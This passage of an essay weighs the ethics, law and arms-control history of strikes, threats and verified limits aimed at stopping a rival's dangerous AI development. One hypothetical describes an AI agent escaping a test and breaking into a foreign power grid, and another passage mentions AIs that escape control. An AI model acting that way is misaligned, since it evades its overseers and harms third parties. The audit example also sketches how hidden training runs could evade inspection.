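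Smaller reductions in AI risk leave some people safer and others in more danger. If the policy removes *x* points of AI risk, people in the warring countries can complain of a net loss of 0.9 − *x* if it goes ahead, and people elsewhere can complain of losing *x* − 0.05 if it doesn't. Frick's view favours the policy when the second complaint is stronger, which requires *x* to exceed about 0.48. Expected value favours it once *x* exceeds 0.25. Between those figures, a government can save lives on balance and still be unable to justify the policy to the people it puts in most danger, many of whom are its own citizens.

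Rüger objects that Frick's view makes too much depend on ignorance. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. The villain will either kill the hostage in the ordinary box or shoot at the other 25, who will survive but be disfigured by splinters. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, a contractualist spares her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage is better off with a 1-in-26 chance of death than with almost certain disfigurement, so Frick's view lets the villain kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should matter. Likewise, on Frick's view, residents of a city would have a much stronger complaint once officials learned that a missile was aimed at it, though their government would be taking the same gamble.

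Another difficulty is compensating the victims. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from a passing aeroplane. Endörfer argues that Jeb deserves compensation for the arm, and that it would be callous to reduce the sum because the accident was unlikely. He therefore thinks contractualists should consider the harm people will foreseeably suffer, as well as their prospects beforehand. Compensation is part of what makes air travel acceptable to people who bear its risks without benefiting from it. Nobody could compensate the dead after a nuclear war, and there might be no government left to pay the survivors.

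### Exceptions for catastrophe

Few deontologists think a constraint should hold even if the world ends. Nozick left open whether people may infringe rights to avert "catastrophic moral horror", and Thomas Nagel and Richard Brandt also allowed that such exceptions might be necessary. Philosophers call this view threshold deontology, in which a constraint holds until enough is at stake, and then the consequences determine what is right.

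Preventing human extinction would meet any sensible threshold, but reducing its probability by two percentage points might not. Suppose the constraint stops applying when an act prevents at least 100 million deaths. If expected deaths count, the policy in the example meets the threshold by preventing 160 million, while a policy that reduced the probability by one point would prevent only 80 million and fail. If the act must probably prevent the catastrophe, both policies fail, because even the stronger one has only a 2% chance of preventing it.

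Counting expected deaths seems better, because otherwise no government could ever infringe anyone's rights to reduce a small risk of extinction, however little harm it did. But once the threshold is passed, the government still has to compare expected values, and it must count the possible nuclear war even if an AI catastrophe would be worse.

### If the rival chooses to retaliate

The attackers might say that a nuclear war would be the rival's fault, because the rival would have chosen to retaliate. Warren Quinn suggested that the constraint against causing harm might not cover remote harms that are more directly due to someone else's wrongdoing. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the case of an arms dealer who can sell weapons to a murderous dictator. The dealer shouldn't sell, even though the dictator will do the killing and will buy the weapons elsewhere if the dealer refuses.

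Farrell (2022), in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, gives the attackers a better argument. He bases self-defence on the principle that if someone wrongfully forces others to choose between harming him and suffering harm themselves, it is fairer for the harm to fall on him. By this principle, if a laboratory recklessly endangers everyone, its owners have no fair complaint when someone destroys their machines.

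That covers the owners and perhaps the officials who backed them, but not the millions of people who would die in a war. The rival could also apply Farrell's principle to the strike, which it would regard as the original wrong. And if other people's choices reduce a government's responsibility for a war, they also reduce its responsibility for an AI catastrophe, since a foreign laboratory would have chosen to build the AI. It seems more reasonable to hold the government responsible for retaliation that it clearly foresaw, even though the rival would share the blame.

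### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen think that a strict constraint against causing harm would forbid almost everything, even driving to the supermarket. The trip slightly delays other drivers, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises an egg. Different people are then born, and some of them cause fatal car accidents while others prevent deaths. Over the centuries, one shopping trip could cause and prevent thousands of deaths.

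Someone driving to the supermarket has no reason to expect the trip to cause more deaths than it prevents, so these effects hardly change its expected value. But suppose someone could earn a dollar by rolling a pair of magic dice, and the roll was equally likely to save a life or kill someone. Most deontologists would say not to roll, because the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the chance of killing. If that is right, people shouldn't drive to the supermarket either, and should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen think this is absurd and conclude that something is wrong with the usual deontological constraints against causing harm.

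One reply is that people aren't responsible for effects they can't foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that there is no good way to define "foreseeable", because a probability too small to matter when one life is at risk could matter a great deal when a million are. Another reply, which follows Frick, is that the shopping trip leaves everyone's prospects as good as before, so nobody has a complaint. MacAskill and Mogensen respond with the example of an ambulance whose software won't brake for a pedestrian if stopping would lead to more deaths on board. Using the software might improve everyone's chances of survival, but they think a town still shouldn't do so.

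Not everyone will agree about the ambulance, and the reply that appeals to people's prospects seems the best of those they reject. It also explains how someone could oppose a strike on a data centre without giving up driving. As far as the driver can tell, a shopping trip doesn't make anyone's chances worse, whereas a strike that removes too little AI risk clearly does. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, takes another approach, defending the distinction between doing and allowing harm and developing a new account of harm to work out how strongly the distinction counts against causing harm in the distant future.

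MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to avoid paralysis by permitting actions that aim to improve the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. Policies against dangerous AI fit that description, and so do efforts to avoid nuclear war. Their argument therefore weakens the case for an absolute veto on risky policies, but it doesn't show that any particular policy is right.

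### When may a state use force?

*Deterrence and Deontology* (McMahan, 1985) explains two of the conditions that just war theory sets for going to war and for fighting one. Proportionality requires that an act's intended good outweigh the harm it may cause, taking probabilities into account. Discrimination forbids intentionally killing civilians. A missile fired at an empty data centre at night could satisfy discrimination, but whether it was proportionate would depend on the risk of escalation, much as in the expected-value calculation.

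Military lawyers also ask whether a data centre is a lawful target. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026), which discusses Iran's strikes on Amazon's facilities, argues that a commercial data centre can sometimes become a military objective if it supports AI used in fighting. The legal test is whether the data centre contributes effectively to military action. A cluster training a dangerous but purely civilian model might not meet this test, even though it is the kind that the attackers fear.

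War must also be a last resort. Scher and colleagues accept this in the notes to their draft treaty, which allow narrow airstrikes only after diplomacy has failed and require a review afterwards to prevent abuse. A government that is ahead can also try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could reduce the chance of a preventive war by giving rivals reason to believe it would not trample them if it gained a decisive advantage from AI. Rivals would only need to be confident enough not to attack. Such assurances are an alternative to war, so a state that had never sought or offered them could hardly call an attack its last resort.

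Even people who accept most wars of self-defence tend to disapprove of preventive attack. The target has not attacked anyone and might never do so. The attacker relies on a forecast, and governments have often misjudged rivals' weapons programmes. If every state could attack a rival for growing stronger, some state would always be entitled to start a war. The philosopher Michael Walzer allowed a state to strike first only when the other side clearly intended harm and was actively preparing it, and when waiting would greatly increase the danger.

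This standard doesn't fit AI well. A laboratory might cause a catastrophe without intending any harm, and by the time the harm was imminent, it could be too late to stop it. That is a good reason for a government to care less about how soon the harm will come and more about whether it will have another chance to act. But it doesn't make up for weak evidence that the project is dangerous.

Walzer also thought that ordinary limits could give way in a "supreme emergency". His example was Britain's position in 1940 and 1941, when a Nazi victory seemed close and bombing German cities was almost the only way to hit back. He thought this might have excused deliberate attacks on civilians for a time, but not the bombing later in the war, when Britain had powerful allies. The danger had to be imminent and far worse than ordinary defeat. Human extinction would be terrible enough, but governments would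 also have to show that it was close and that nothing safer would stop it. A remedy that might kill billions is also much harder to defend than the bombing in Walzer's example.

### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". According to ARROWS's *Predictive Defense Systems and Pre-Emptive Strikes under International Law*, treaty law doesn't settle whether a state may act before the attack comes. Lawyers who think a state may do so still require an imminent threat and a necessary and proportionate response. Training an AI model is not an armed attack, and it would be hard to show that an attack was imminent just because training had begun.

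Some advocates want to extend self-defence to cover action against dangerous AI. *Article XII*, a draft treaty clause from If Anyone Builds It, cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that seeking dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war. It criticises Rehman and his RAND colleagues for calling threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", arguing that this mistakes self-defence for aggression.

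States that joined the treaty could agree to let others act against illegal projects on their territory. But they couldn't sign away the rights of a country that stayed out, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, duties under the Charter override those under other treaties. The Security Council could authorise force against a small holdout, but not against the United States, China or Russia, because each has a veto.

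A law can be wrong, and few people would let humanity die to obey one. But a government that claimed a right to bomb any AI project it feared would give its rivals the same excuse to bomb that government's projects.

### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

A government might hope to avoid all this by making a threat it never has to carry out. Philosophers argued about such threats during the Cold War, when the superpowers kept the peace partly by threatening to kill millions of innocent people.

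Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, although retaliation would be a pointless massacre. He argued that the country should form this intention, even though most people think it is wrong to intend to do something wrong, because the intention will probably prevent the attack, and then nobody has to act on it. He also argued that leaders who were both rational and good couldn't sincerely intend to retaliate, because they would know that they had conclusive reasons not to.

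Kavka's argument holds only if the threat is very likely to work. Nuclear deterrence requires a rival only to refrain from an attack it may have little wish to launch, but a threat against a data centre requires it to give up something it badly wants. titotal put the chance that such a threat would succeed below 1%. If that is even roughly right, Kavka's defence fails, because the government would probably have to back down or carry out the threat.

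McMahan also rejected the view that deterrence is wrong simply because of the intention behind it. If such intentions were absolutely forbidden, making a successful threat would be as wrong as using the weapons, which he found absurd. He imagined two countries facing the same enemy. The first firmly intends to retaliate if attacked. The second's leaders have scruples and refuse to decide whether they would, but the enemy senses their doubt and is more likely to attack, so they are more likely to fire their missiles. If deterrence were wrong because of the intention, only the first country would be acting wrongly, even though it is less likely to use its weapons.

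He proposed instead that it is wrong, other things being equal, to risk doing wrong or to support a policy that carries that risk. How wrong depends on the size of the risk and on the alternative. In the middle estimates used earlier for a threat against a data centre, the rival had a 60% chance of defying the threat, and the government then had a 20% chance of striking. If the strike would be wrong, making the threat carries a 12% chance of doing wrong. Bluffing would lower that chance, but McMahan doubted that a democracy could bluff about something so serious, since officers down the chain of command must be ready to obey.

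International law comes to a similar conclusion more simply. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that threatening to use force is unlawful if using it would be. The court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and his co-authors deny that they advocate attacks on AI facilities. But a government that adopted their doctrine would still need to justify the risk of having to carry out its threats.

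### Four policies and the objections to them

These objections don't apply equally to everything a government might do to slow a rival's AI work.

| Objection | Export control | Cyber sabotage | Threat to strike | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It causes harm directly | Mostly no, since it withholds goods | Yes, to property, and to people if it cuts their power | No, unless the government carries it out | Yes |
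| It puts people at risk of war without their consent | Slightly, through the rival's later choices | Yes, especially if the rival mistakes it for preparation for war | Yes | Yes, most of all |
| It breaks the Charter's ban on force | No | Disputed when it does no physical damage | Yes, if the strike would be unlawful | Yes, without an armed attack or Security Council approval |
| It commits the government to a possible later wrong | No | Not by itself | Yes | The strike may itself be the wrong |

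Export controls are the easiest measure to defend. A state has no general duty to sell its rival advanced chips, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice found that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not break the customary rule against intervention. Controls become harder to defend when they stop companies in other countries from selling their own goods, or when they threaten a population's food or fuel. A government that expected its controls to provoke a war couldn't excuse itself by saying that it had only refused to trade. Some American officials feared that an oil embargo on Japan would provoke one.

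The harm from sabotage varies much more. Corrupting a training run might hurt nobody, while shutting down a power plant could kill hospital patients. Secrecy also makes sabotage harder to justify to the people it endangers, because they can't object to a risk they don't know about.

Threatening a strike can do less harm than either striking or not striking, if the rival gives in. If the rival refuses, the government must decide whether to strike, and the threat gives it no new right to do so. Its leaders may fear losing credibility if they back down, but that is a poor reason to start a war. They should decide whether a strike would be right before they threaten one.

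## What did arms control trade away, and can a policy lower both risks?

A government that decides not to threaten a strike still has to deal with its rival's AI project. It could negotiate, but agreements are also dangerous because one side may comply while the other cheats. American and Soviet leaders faced this problem throughout the Cold War, and in some of their best-known treaties they accepted one danger to reduce another.

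### The test ban of 1963

Nuclear tests spread radioactive fallout and helped both superpowers design better weapons. By early 1963 both governments said they wanted to ban all tests, but they disagreed about inspections. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from abroad, but seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), Khrushchev offered three visits a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not seismologists' estimates. Inspectors could also spy, so each extra visit would reassure the Americans but worry the Soviets.

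Suppose that seismographs picked up 50 unexplained tremors a year in the Soviet Union, that five were secret tests, and that inspectors chose at random which sites to visit. Three visits would give them a 28% chance of inspecting at least one test site, and seven would give them a 55% chance. These figures are invented, and real inspectors would pick the most suspicious tremors, but four more visits could have made cheating much riskier.

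The fair way to judge a test ban was to compare a few small secret tests under a ban with unlimited testing by both sides without one. American opponents feared that the Soviets would learn from secret tests while the United States kept its word, but without a ban the Soviets could test openly as often as they liked.

The negotiators never agreed on how many inspections to allow. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which needed inspectors to verify. The ban did a lot for public health because fallout fell sharply, even though France and China did not sign and went on testing in the open air for years. It did little to slow the arms race. Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests to win over his generals and the Senate, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

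An AI agreement could have the same result. If governments limited only large training runs because those are the easiest to check, laboratories might put more effort into better algorithms or many smaller runs.

### Accepting vulnerability in 1972

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each superpower to defend only two areas against missiles, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors in each. Each government therefore agreed to leave most of its people exposed to the other's weapons.

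Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and one side builds a defence that can stop 100. The defence hardly helps against a full attack, since 900 missiles still get through. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 900 of the rival's missiles, the defence can stop the remaining 100. A rival that foresees this may build more missiles or plan to fire them sooner in a crisis. The treaty's supporters concluded that both sides would be safer without large defences.

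Arms controllers who limited defences accepted that a war would be more destructive in order to make war less likely. If a war would kill 100 million people and has a 5% chance of happening, it causes 5 million expected deaths. A defence that would save a fifth of the victims reduces expected deaths only if the chance of war stays below 6.25%.

Donald Brennan, an American defence analyst, thought it perverse for a government to leave its own citizens defenceless on purpose. He popularised the acronym MAD, for mutual assured destruction, to mock the idea. Without defences, citizens also had no protection against an accidental launch or a leader whom threats did not deter. President Reagan shared this discomfort and in 1983 called for a shield that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The treaty also did not stop the race in offensive weapons, because the two countries went on adding warheads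 to their missiles. Its supporters can answer, though nobody can test this, that both sides would have added even more to overcome defences.

President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002 because he wanted a defence against small arsenals, such as the one North Korea might build. Critics had predicted a new arms race, but at first they seemed wrong, because Bush and Putin had just agreed to cut their countries' deployed strategic warheads by about two-thirds. Russia responded to the withdrawal, however, by abandoning START II, a treaty not yet in force that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads each. In 2018 Putin unveiled a nuclear-powered cruise missile and other new weapons, which he presented as an answer to American missile defence.

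Putin had reasons to blame Washington for weapons he may have wanted anyway. The United States deployed only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, far too few to stop a Russian attack. But military planners in Moscow and Beijing had to consider what the United States might build later, and in 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger shield. The critics were probably right about the effect's direction but too confident about how soon it would come.

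### Nuclear arms control in late 2026

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September the Kremlin said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

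Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but announced no talks on reducing weapons. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), China has consistently rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries' arsenals. *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) noted that Trump's stated goal had been denuclearisation.

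An agreement on AI would therefore have to come from governments that have let the last limits on their nuclear arsenals lapse. A confrontation over a data centre would also be more dangerous now, because neither the United States nor Russia has inspectors counting the other's missiles.

### Limits on large training runs

A risk-superior AI policy would lower the risks of both AI catastrophe and war, pushing out the risk protection frontier. Verified limits on AI training might do this, because large training runs need buildings, electricity and chips that are hard to hide.

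Daley describes one demanding version. The United States and China would have to declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation, and would prohibit any that were not both declared and monitored. Laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A joint secretariat would compare those records with inventories of chips and ask for a visit if they didn't match. Chips could eventually use cryptography to prove how their owners had used them without revealing how the model was trained.

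The comparison would work much like an audit. An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 100,000 of them perform about 10^26 in a month. If the records account for only 90% of that, the missing tenth could hide a run of 10^25 operations. A cheater could hide a run ten times larger by spreading it over ten months, so inspectors would have to take small, recurring gaps seriously.

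Declarations alone would mainly reduce the risk of war, because each government would be less likely to be surprised by a rival's breakthrough and panic. They would reduce AI risk only if they led someone to slow down or improve safety. A cap on the size of training runs would reduce AI risk more, but governments would have to give up more.

Even declarations need a shared interest. Daley assumes that both countries expect development to continue and that neither thinks a small lead will become permanent. A government that expected a lasting monopoly would have no reason to warn its rival. Better monitoring can also make agreement harder. An AI that helps inspectors find cheating in chip records may help them work out a laboratory's secrets, so the laboratory's government may give them less access. Opponents of an agreement in the inspectors' country can then cite the remaining doubt to demand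 more access than the other side will allow. An agreement would also need other states' cooperation, since they host chips and cloud services.

### Notifications and crisis channels

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. In 1988 they agreed to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack.

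AI accidents could cause similar confusion. Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into the network of a Chinese power company. Officials in Beijing might reasonably think the United States was preparing to black out a city. A quick call from Washington to explain the accident would reduce the risk of war, and technical details shared on the call might help them contain the agent.

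A crisis channel is inexpensive, and the nuclear specialists whom Williams and colleagues surveyed expected a secure one among all nuclear powers to help noticeably. But it works only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The person who answers also has to believe the caller, but a government that was sabotaging its rival would also call it an accident. A channel also wouldn't stop a laboratory from building a system that it couldn't control.

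### Red lines that begin below force

Governments could agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and how they would respond. An undeclared training run might lead first to a demand for an explanation within days, then an inspection, then a halt in chip deliveries and maintenance, and then wider sanctions. The other governments could also suspend their own limits. Each step would give the accused government a chance to correct a mistake before the dispute became a contest over who would back down.

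The ABM Treaty shows that diplomatic pressure can reverse a violation, but slowly. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The United States complained for years, then refused to sign a new strategic arms treaty until the radar came down. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. The unfinished radar had done little harm by then. A forbidden training run could be over in months, so the penalties for one would have to start almost automatically.

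Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes assumes that an agreement without force behind it would leave AI risk unchanged, because a government that badly wanted superintelligence would accept the sanctions and carry on. Some history supports this. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the world's largest germ-weapons programme. An AI agreement could even make things worse if the honest members slowed down while a cheater took the lead.

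Whether penalties short of force can work depends on what cheating is worth. Let *g* be a government's gain from cheating, *d* the chance that inspectors catch it and *L* what the penalties would cost it. Cheating doesn't pay when

*d* × *L* > *g*

If *d* is 60% and *L* is 20, the expected penalty is 12, which is enough to deter a government that would gain 10. Improving detection to 90% raises the expected penalty to 18 without threatening anybody. But if the government thinks superintelligence would bring it permanent dominance, worth 1,000 on the same scale, no sanction is large enough. A threat of airstrikes might not deter it either, unless it expected the strikes to succeed.

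Supporters of a weaker agreement can also reply that it would restrain the members' own laboratories, which may be the most dangerous. If the United States and China both kept to a limit, the remaining AI risk would come from less advanced projects elsewhere. Since such an agreement need not raise the risk of war, even a modest chance of success could justify it. This reply seems right as long as inspectors can detect cheating early enough for the other members to respond. Otherwise, members are more likely to cheat in secret, as the Soviet Union did with its germ-weapons programme.

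### Assurances from the leading state

*Demonstrating Restraint* explains why an American promise not to threaten rivals' survival could help even if the rivals didn't fully believe it. A rival might already doubt that AI can give any country a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that Washington would use it to trample other countries. If the rival puts the three chances at 50%, 50% and 40%, it sees a 10% chance of being trampled. Assurances that cut the last figure to 20% would lower that chance to 5%.

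A president can make such a promise more believable by announcing it publicly, so that breaking it would damage the country's reputation. But permanent dominance might be worth far more than a reputation. A government that planned to trample its rivals would make the same promise and wait. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. The next president might not feel bound by the promise, and the current one might change once nobody could resist.

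The paper therefore also considers steps that would make trampling difficult or impossible, though some depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. It suggests the United States could start with measures such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how its models behave. It responds to the complaint that this rewards adversaries by arguing that the United States would benefit from avoiding a terrible war. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win.

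Assurances would mostly affect the risk of war. They could also reduce AI risk indirectly, since a government that fears for its survival may cut corners on safety to catch up. They would not prevent a laboratory in the leading country from losing control of its system.

### Resilience

Frelinger and Mueller drew inspiration for their strategy of resilience and countermeasures from developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry, such as missile submarines. An enemy couldn't find all the submarines, so neither side had to fire early for fear of losing all its nuclear weapons.

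A country might spread its AI computing over more sites, store spare electrical transformers and protect its power grid from hackers. An attacker would then gain less by striking first, and the defender would have less reason to panic.

Frelinger and Mueller do not propose to restrict the pace of AI progress, so resilience of this kind leaves much of the AI risk in place. It also weakens sabotage as a deterrent, since a data centre that can survive an attack is harder for a frightened rival to stop. Countermeasures that protect a country from its rival's weapons could also help it strike first, as with missile defences in 1972. Some investments, such as better-secured software and faster vaccine production, avoid these problems. They would help against a hostile state, a criminal with a capable model or an AI that had escaped control, and they do not look much like preparation for an attack.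 They are probably the safest choice on both risks, but they would do little against a superintelligence determined to win.

### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University noted reports that both sides had left the subject mainly to their trade negotiators. This was practical because those teams already met often, but it also made it easier for either side to bargain over AI safety along with chips and tariffs.

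In Washington in September, the U.S. and Chinese leaders agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to disclose. The leaders also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

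Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The next week Washington tightened its chip controls, and three days later Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions.

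Trump said that he and Xi both thought guardrails for AI were good. On the same day, he opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of the U.S.-China AI dialogue as scheduled for that month. It argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

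So far the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not to limit anything. This probably lowers the risk of war a little and barely changes the risk from AI. The talks continued despite new chip controls, which is mildly encouraging.

### A procedure for deciding

A government choosing among such policies should first list its realistic options, including doing nothing, and estimate how each would change both risks over the same period. The figures below are invented and cover ten years. As before, the assumed death toll is 8 billion for an AI catastrophe and 2 billion for a war.

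| Policy, compared with doing nothing | AI risk removed (points) | War risk added (points) | Net expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training runs and a crisis channel | 0.3 | −0.2 | 28 million |
| Verified cap with penalties short of force | 1.0 | −0.1 | 82 million |
| The same cap, backed by a threat of airstrikes | 1.3 | 2.0 | 64 million |
| An ultimatum without an agreement | 0.1 | 1.0 | −12 million |

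The cap backed by the threat of airstrikes is much better than doing nothing, but the government should also compare it with the cap alone. The threat removes another 0.3 points of AI risk and adds 2.1 points of war risk, so it breaks even only if an AI catastrophe is seven times as bad as a war. With these death tolls it is four times as bad, so the cap alone is better. Someone who counts all future generations may put the ratio well above seven and keep the threat. This comparison shows the government what its advisers disagree about, and it should check whether the answer changes within the range of honest estimates.

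It should then ask whether the policy is lawful, whether it could justify the policy to the people endangered by it, and whether carrying out any threat the policy contains would be right. A policy that is expected to save the most lives may still fail these tests.

Officials responsible for AI safety and officials responsible for preventing war should each estimate, in writing, how a policy would change both the risk of war and the risk of AI catastrophe before seeing the other group's figures. If the war-prevention officials think a threat would add five percentage points of war risk and the AI officials think it would add half a point, the head of government needs to know why they disagree before approving the threat.

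Finally, the government should decide in advance what would make it change course. It might drop a threat if the rival accepts inspections, or lift export controls if its own companies use the extra time only to race ahead. Threats should lapse unless leaders renew them, so that a risk accepted in an emergency doesn't become permanent through neglect. Agreed limits should instead continue until a member gives notice and explains why. New START had a fixed end date, and the two governments had no replacement ready when it expired.
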